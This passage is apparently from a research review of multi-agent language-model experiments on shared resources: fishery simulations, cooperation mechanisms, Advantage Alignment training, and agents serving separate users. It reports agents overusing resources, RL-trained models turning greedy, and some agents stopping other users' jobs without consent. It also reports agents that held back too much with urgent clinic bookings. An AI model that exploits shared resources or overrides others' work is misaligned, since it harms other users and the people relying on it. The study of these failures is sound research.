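Rehm did not add an egoist, so the 1.6% does not show that agents would protect one. The expulsions were meant to leave fewer agents to feed, and an agent could be targeted without having done anything wrong. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named members would have removed at least two at once, often including the agent that proposed it.

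In a separate test, Rehm showed agents the same expulsion law with different notes attached. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the note said that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the law provided. It fell by only 10 points when the note said that the expelled agent would die. An egoist that had ignored a public warning would meet the three requirements, so a group might be more willing to expel it, but nobody has tested this.

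In another test, agents approved an expulsion law in 8.3% of votes when it would remove a named member immediately, and in 54.7% when it would remove someone only in a later round and the ballot named nobody. A rule such as "anyone who exceeds the cap twice must leave" names no one at first, so a group that wants to be able to expel an egoist should probably adopt the rule before it has an egoist.

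Egoists can also benefit from expulsion. If five agents share a healthy lake and expel one, each remaining agent's sustainable share rises from 10 tons to 12.5. In Rehm's test, telling agents in a note to act in their own interest raised support for expelling someone else by 13 points. Requiring evidence and a warning would therefore protect cooperative members from an egoist and also give them a fair way to remove it.

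Three changes to the harshest version show why groups failed. More reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every group that succeeded did so by reducing its number of members. Starting the treasury with 100 units raised the rate by the same amount, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning can therefore help a group when its agents have a binding remedy to reason about, even though reasoning led the o1 models to free-ride.

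### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A group can change the game so that cooperating is in each player's interest from the start, instead of punishing defectors afterwards. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this in four dilemmas for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They tested six models against each other in every combination. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does.

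**Repetition.** After each round, the same players meet again with probability δ = 0.8, and they can see the last three rounds. If both players would respond to a defection by defecting from then on, cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ) and defection is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ is at least 0.5, so 0.8 is well above the threshold.

**Reputation.** Players meet new partners every round and can see what each partner did before. In one version, they can also see how their partner's earlier partners behaved, which helps them tell a selfish defection from a justified one.

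**Mediation.** Players can delegate their decision to a mediator that follows a public plan. A good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on its own.

**Contracts.** Players can agree to pay each other depending on how they act. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must pay it 2 points. The defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Whatever the other player does, a player now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

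The agents write the mediator's plan or the contract themselves and vote on the proposals. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation among selfish players, provided that players in the repeated settings are patient enough and that the reputation mechanism uses the fuller history. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

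| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, without them | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

These results are particularly relevant to egoists because every agent was instructed to maximise its own points. With contracts and mediators, most agents still cooperated, and most of their explanations appealed to self-interest. Imitating high earners spread cooperation here because the rules had made cooperation more profitable, whereas it spread selfishness in the large groups studied by Willis and colleagues.

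Reputation did worse partly because the models did little to reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. When a partner had just defected, they defected in 80% to 100% of cases.

High cooperation didn't always lead to equal rewards. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned from an equal share of the rewards of full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. The gap narrowed considerably once the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

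A similar contract for the lake could charge an agent one ton for every ton it takes above 10 and share the payment among the others. An egoist would then gain nothing by overfishing. But the contract would have to bind the egoist, who would rather stay outside it and keep fishing while the others hold back. It would also need accurate records of catches and a way to collect the payment, both of which the software provides in CoopEval. The contract also wouldn't stop a spiteful agent, who might pay the charge to make the lake collapse.

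Repetition is even harder to transfer, because retaliation in a fishery hurts every member, not only the defector. The GovSim agents already meet every month, so repetition alone isn't enough to prevent overfishing.

### Training agents to reciprocate

All the remedies so far change the rules around the agents. Training can change the agents themselves, but the usual method may make them more selfish. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to high rewards. Models from several families were trained to maximise their own reward in three repeated two-player games, and they became greedy in all three without being told to be selfish.

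In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each round, they draw rock, paper or scissors, and the winner values each coin at 10 points and the loser at 1. Neither knows the other's draw, but they can exchange messages before asking for coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to their request. Two greedy players each ask for all ten and get five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they always give all ten to the player who values them more, they average 50.

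Agents trained with the pair's total score as their reward cooperated very well with each other, but a greedy agent could easily exploit them. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that trains agents to cooperate with those who treat them well.

The method relies on an agent's "advantage", which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

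A₁ + βδA₂P

where A₂ is the partner's advantage from the same round, P is a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well with this partner, P is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, P is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

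Suppose a generous action lowers the agent's advantage by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3, and let β and δ equal 1. Ordinary training gives the action a score of −1 and so always discourages it. Under Advantage Alignment, if the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the score is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training encourages the action. If they add up to −2, the score is −7, and training discourages the action more strongly than ordinary training does. The agent learns something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its partner's last move.

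The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B. "Team-reward" agents are those trained on the pair's total.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Team-reward | Team-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team-reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
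| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Team-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent earned 50.6 points a round with a team-reward partner but only 30.0 with one trained with Advantage Alignment, where it would have earned more by cooperating. Piche and colleagues checked this by training new agents to maximize their own reward against a fixed opponent. The new agents learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort but to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents. This is the clearest case of a remedy turning selfish learners into cooperative ones, because the new agents were trained only for their own reward throughout.

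The trained agents still took more than their share from team-reward partners, so the most generous members of a mixed group could lose out. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended with greedy agents, and the method failed in all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, though Piche and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for it.

All three games have only two players, so an agent can easily direct its response at the right one. In a five-agent fishery, the rule would need to account for several partners, including some who had cooperated. Agents trained to reciprocate would probably need a fine or another targeted penalty to use against an offender.

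### Which remedies work against an egoist

An egoistic agent responds to a remedy only if it changes what the agent can earn. Some of the remedies do this, others limit how much the agent can take, and the rest depend on group members who already want the resource to last.

| Remedy | Effect on an egoist | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and binding contracts | Deter it | Reliable monitoring, and a payment at least as large as its expected gain |
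| Partners trained to reciprocate | Deter it if it is patient enough or learns from its results | A way to respond without hurting the others |
| Enforced catch caps | Limit what it can take | A majority that approves the cap, and automatic enforcement |
| Expulsion | Ends its harvest | Members willing to vote for it, and protection against its misuse |
| Elections | Can keep it out of office but not off the lake | Voters who recognise it |
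| Quotas and policies that nobody enforces, and the "if everyone" sentence | Little, unless restraint already pays | Members who misjudge the limit or need to agree on one |

A patient egoist is the exception in the last row, because it may need only the correct limit and some assurance that the others will keep to it.

Caps have an advantage over fines because they also work on agents that can't calculate, don't care about the future or want to harm the others. If an enforced cap stops everyone from taking more than 10 tons, a full lake survives even if all five agents are egoists. A looser cap works only if some agents choose to take less than it allows. If the cap is 14 tons, four members who take 9 tons each leave room for one egoist at 14, as in the earlier example. With two egoists, the total would be 55 tons, and the lake would eventually collapse.

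A fixed cap, like a fixed quota, becomes too high once the stock has fallen, so the law has to lower the cap as the stock shrinks. Rehm's agents could write such a law because their programs can read the current stock, but his experiment didn't include an egoist. The groups in Faulkner and colleagues' study included selfish members but had no binding laws. It is therefore still unknown how well a group would write and maintain a cap if one of its voters were an egoist.

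## Whether the games reveal norms, and how far the results carry over

The experiments with egoists suggest that a single selfish agent can upset a group of AI agents that would otherwise manage a shared resource well. Applying this conclusion outside the simulations requires four assumptions:

1. The agents hold back because they follow a norm, which the egoist then breaks.
2. The selfish agents that researchers insert resemble agents that people will deploy.
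3. The game has the same structure as the resources that real agents share.
4. The results hold for other models, prompts and group sizes.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. If the agents hold back out of habit, for example, an egoist can still ruin the lake, but its success is not evidence about norms.

### Norms, habits and calculations

Piatti and colleagues present the greedy newcomer as a test of norm robustness, which assumes that the original agents had a norm. But an agent could take 10 tons every month for several reasons.

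In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sets out conditions for a social norm. Enough members of the group must know that the rule applies to their situation, and they must prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with sanctions if they don't. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm because people do it whatever others do. Driving on the right depends on what others do, but it is a convention because nobody gains by driving on the left once others drive on the right. Social norms apply where interests conflict, so members are tempted to break them. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, also separates them from moral rules, which people feel bound by even if nobody else complies.

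These explanations differ in what would make an agent raise its catch.

| Why the agent takes 10 tons | When it would take more |
|---|---|
| Habit, or a number copied from the prompt | If the text it reads changed |
| Calculation of its own best catch | Whenever taking more would raise its own total |
| Convention | If the others moved to a different quota |
| Social norm | If it stopped believing that the others comply, or that they expect it to comply |
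| Moral rule | Not because of anything the others do or expect |

For patient agents, the 10-ton quota is closer to a convention than to a social norm, because even a selfish agent does best by keeping to the quota if it expects the others to do so. GovSim encourages this patience by telling agents to earn as much as possible in the long run.

GovSim provides some evidence that agents expect compliance. The agents' notes record agreed limits, and Piatti and colleagues report that a catch far above the limit causes "noticeable concern" among the others. Only 1% of remarks were classed as excuses or punishment, but this probably understates how often agents object, because the researchers counted disagreement as negotiation and pointing out a problem as sharing information.

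A better test would change what an agent believes about the others. Researchers could tell one agent that the others have abandoned the limit, and tell another that they still keep to it but no longer mind how much the agent takes. If overfishing benefited the agent in both cases, one following a social norm should take more in both, while one acting from habit should not change. An egoist would already be overfishing. GovSim's reasoning tests come closest to this, since in one of them a model has to predict the others' catches, but it doesn't have to predict what they would object to.

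Agents also object to each other outside these games. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) studied posts on a social network for AI agents and found that risky instructions were more likely than other posts to attract replies that enforced a norm. On the same network, *MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 communities that discussed a token-trading protocol but had not been overrun by its posts, and found that members complained about the protocol in half of them. Complaints are weaker evidence than changed behaviour, and neither result shows that the offenders stopped. When researchers ask for objections, the objections may only show that agents follow instructions. The prompt in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, for example, makes every agent responsible for reporting violations.

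### Who supplies the goal

A definition based on beliefs and expectations may miss norms that AI systems sustain in some other way, according to Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They propose three tests that look only at behaviour:

1. Does the members' behaviour become more alike?
2. Does the shared behaviour disappear when members can no longer reward or punish each other? If it persists, it may still be a norm that the same group enforced earlier.
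3. Does the group settle on different behaviours when researchers run it many times under similar conditions?

The last test rules out behaviour that the situation forces on everyone. Anagnou and Salge give the example of trading firms that compete to react fastest to prices. A new cable cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The firms influence one another, but their speed is not a norm because firms in every such market push towards the highest possible speed.

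Successful fishery groups pass the first test, but the second is hard to apply to them because every catch affects the other agents' income. Removing the discussion made overuse worse, but it also removed a way for agents to share the correct limit.

The third test gives the strongest evidence against a norm. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups reached the same efficiency in every baseline run, and GPT-4o's average catch was the same in the original study and the rerun. If the groups were making their own rules, some might settle on 8 tons and others on 10. Groups running the same model keep reaching the same number, so it probably comes from the model or the prompt rather than from interaction within the group. However, GovSim's temperature of zero also suppresses the small differences that could lead groups to different rules.

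Other experiments with language models do pass. In a naming game that Anagnou and Salge discuss, 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each population settled on one name, which varied between runs. A follow-up used simulated agents to study larger populations and found that the same word always won once the population exceeded a certain size. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The same behaviour can therefore count as a norm in a small population but not in a large one.

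Anagnou and Salge mainly object that the experimenters supply both the rules of the world and the agents' goals. If the prompt tells agents to maximise points and the rules reward cooperation, the payoffs largely explain why they cooperate. Outside the laboratory, a purchasing agent might be told to "get a good deal" while also trying to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either. Its behaviour would depend on what training has made it treat as important. Many experiments on people also specify payoffs, but researchers know far more about what people care about outside the laboratory.

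Models may also recognise a well-known game and repeat what they have read about it. This is unlikely to explain the 2024 GovSim results, because performance differed between the lake, pasture and river scenarios, and a model that recognised the problem they share should have done equally well in all three. It is a bigger concern for newer models, whose training data may include GovSim itself.

There is some evidence that models bring social concerns of their own to these games. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with others because they may be right from agreeing in order to be accepted. The models voted on questions with no correct answer after hearing their peers argue for the other option. According to Anagnou and Salge, five of the six models conformed more when acceptance was at stake, for example when the ballot was named or they would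 keep working with the same peers. Social pressure could therefore help maintain a catch limit even if the prompt didn't mention approval. But the peers in that experiment were simulated, and agreeing in a vote is a smaller sacrifice than giving up fish.

### Prompted egoists and agents that serve one user

An agent that works for one person may take too much without being told to be greedy. It has only that person's request, and others' needs may conflict with it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings:

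- Researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one example, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million.
- Programmers shared one or two machines for testing code before a release, with too little time to test everything.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone with a routine appointment had to move.
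- Groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a special request.

The table shows the results for two Claude models when separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
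| Code testing: value of changes released, compared with the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Little of this behavior resembles the greedy newcomer's. With the token budget, many agents never acted. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, agents often held back too much. Opus 5 frequently booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's.

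The behaviour closest to exploitation was stopping or shrinking another user's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so some of these agents may have been making room for more important jobs.

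The comparison also changes two things at once, because a coordinator both serves everyone and sees every request in one place, whereas separate agents have to find out what the others need. Missing information explains part of the gap. In the shared orders and bookings, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view before committing in only 47% to 67% of cases. When failed runs were simply tried again, Opus 5 agents honoured the request 46% of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. In the code-testing setting, Opus 5 agents that knew which changes mattered most did about as well as a team with a leader. A clearer test of loyalty to one user would give the coordinator and the separate agents the same information.

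An agent that serves one user may also aim to take less than an egoist in the fishery. A researcher's agent can stop when its jobs are finished, but a fisherman told to earn as much as possible has no such stopping point. The user may not want a ruthless agent either. In two games about dividing money, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people thought a model acting for them should be neither ungenerous nor too generous. The firm instructions in the greedy-agent experiments are therefore best seen as a stress test. The experiments could still resemble cases where a user demands as much as possible, or where a model became greedy through training on its own reward.

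### Lakes, servers and roads

AI systems already overuse shared resources on the internet. Willis and colleagues, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, cite a case in which crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, were collecting training data from small code-hosting sites and sent so many requests that some sites went down, apparently by accident. This is a commons problem in that each crawler gets data while everyone who uses the site loses access, though it also shows that real cases can differ from a lake.

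| Resource | Recovery after overuse | What users can see | Who can identify an over-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim's lake | The remaining fish double each month, but below 5 tons the fishery is lost | Every agent's catch | Every agent, by name |
| Online service with a limit on requests | Full capacity returns when the excess requests stop | Their own delays | The operator |
| Overnight token budget | None until the next budget | The shared jobs, which they can also stop | Other users and the operator |
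| Small website visited by crawlers | Access returns once the site can handle the traffic | Slow or missing pages | The site's owner, if the crawler identifies itself |

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute but receives 105. If the extra requests wait in a queue, the backlog is 15 after three minutes, and it clears once demand falls. In the earlier fishery example, the same excess grew into a shortfall of 70 tons. Small excesses therefore do much less harm to the service than to the fishery.

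Unlike the fish stock, capacity returns in full, so heavy use today doesn't reduce what a selfish agent can get tomorrow. Even a patient one has no reason to hold back unless other users react or the operator penalises heavy use. Results about patience in the fishery therefore carry over poorly to services of this kind.

Willis and colleagues describe assistants on such a service as anonymous to each other and unable to negotiate. They can't complain to an over-user by name, as GovSim's agents do, and they decide too quickly for their users to approve each decision. But most such services have an operator who can count requests and enforce a cap. The same is true of computing clusters, and Slurm, which schedules jobs on many of them, already includes a method for sharing time between users. Enforced limits may be easier to introduce on these systems than at the lake. They are harder to enforce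 on a small website if its operator can't tell which visitors are crawlers or who runs them.

Some shared resources also require agents to act differently from each other. Five identical agents fishing a lake can succeed by all taking 10 tons, but on a road network they cause a traffic jam if they all choose the same route. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and warned them that others might follow it. The agents then crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. A well-informed egoist would have switched roads, helping both itself and the group.

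Groups can do better when their members receive different information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete at most eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when their members' prompts contained different numbers, compared with 6.00 without a number and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Gemini's groups also improved, but Haiku chose the same option in every condition. GovSim's self-play runs can't reveal failures caused by agents making similar choices, because such choices are an advantage at the lake.

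### How much depends on the model, the wording and the number of runs

Few of the fishery studies repeat a condition often enough to measure its success rate well. A group with a true survival rate of 70% would survive all of five runs about 17% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes runs easier to reproduce, but five nearly identical runs mostly test one path through one prompt. They give little evidence of what would happen if the same lake were described differently.

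Shen and colleagues tested this directly by adding statements about how the agents regard one another, while keeping the rules of the fishery the same. Each pair had a score of 1 (most positive) or −1 (most negative) for their attitude to each other, their trust, or how readily they followed each other's proposals. The researchers ran each condition five times with each of four models, at a temperature of 0.8, and combined the usual GovSim measures into an overall score of up to 100.

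In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored about 81 points more when all relations were positive than when all were negative, whichever kind of relation the prompt described. The effect was much less certain for Qwen-3-32B. Its groups scored 21 points lower when agents had positive rather than negative scores for following each other's proposals, but the 95% interval ran from 52 points lower to 16 points higher. Across all four models and three kinds of relation, scores were clearly higher with positive relations in ten of twelve comparisons.

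However, positive statements did not reliably improve on the ordinary prompt. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with them as with no statement, and GPT-4.1-mini sometimes did worse. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral, instead of not mentioning relations, lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons in groups of three.

In the greedy-newcomer experiment, the original agents had an extra instruction to care about their village, which could explain some of the difference from ordinary groups. A cleaner comparison would use the same instruction in groups with and without the newcomer.

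The results may also not hold for larger groups. Most of the fishery studies use three to eight agents, and Willis and colleagues found worse results in groups of 64. Agents can also fail in other ways as a group grows. For example, extrapolating from a five-agent lake would not have predicted the inactive agents with the token budget.

### The case for simple games

Researchers who use these games acknowledge that real resources are more complicated. Piatti and colleagues argue that simple scenarios let them study the principles of cooperation more systematically, and that these scenarios were already difficult for the models of the time. In the fishery, a researcher can remove the chat, add one egoist or change the growth rate while keeping everything else the same, which few deployed systems would allow. The simplicity also lets researchers calculate what a selfish or a perfectly cooperative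 agent should do, and so notice when a model does neither.

Simple games also take little compute and time, especially if the model writes its strategy as a program, as in Willis and colleagues' study. A developer can then read the program and reject it before anyone uses it. By contrast, running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with one Opus 5 agent per user takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running them one after another with every arrangement of agents takes about 370 hours.

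This is a good argument for using the games to find failures before deployment. If a model empties a simulated lake after reading the rules and promising not to, its developer has a reason to investigate before letting it manage a shared budget. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, since success in one simple game doesn't even guarantee success in another, as GPT-5.4 Mini's results in Rehm's fishery and the energy reserve showed.

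Records of real systems could help to show whether norms exist outside the games. Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs to reconstruct a deployed group of agents at a particular moment, then rerunning what followed with one change, such as removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other. If the agents then stopped showing restraint, that would be evidence of a norm that nobody had written into a game.
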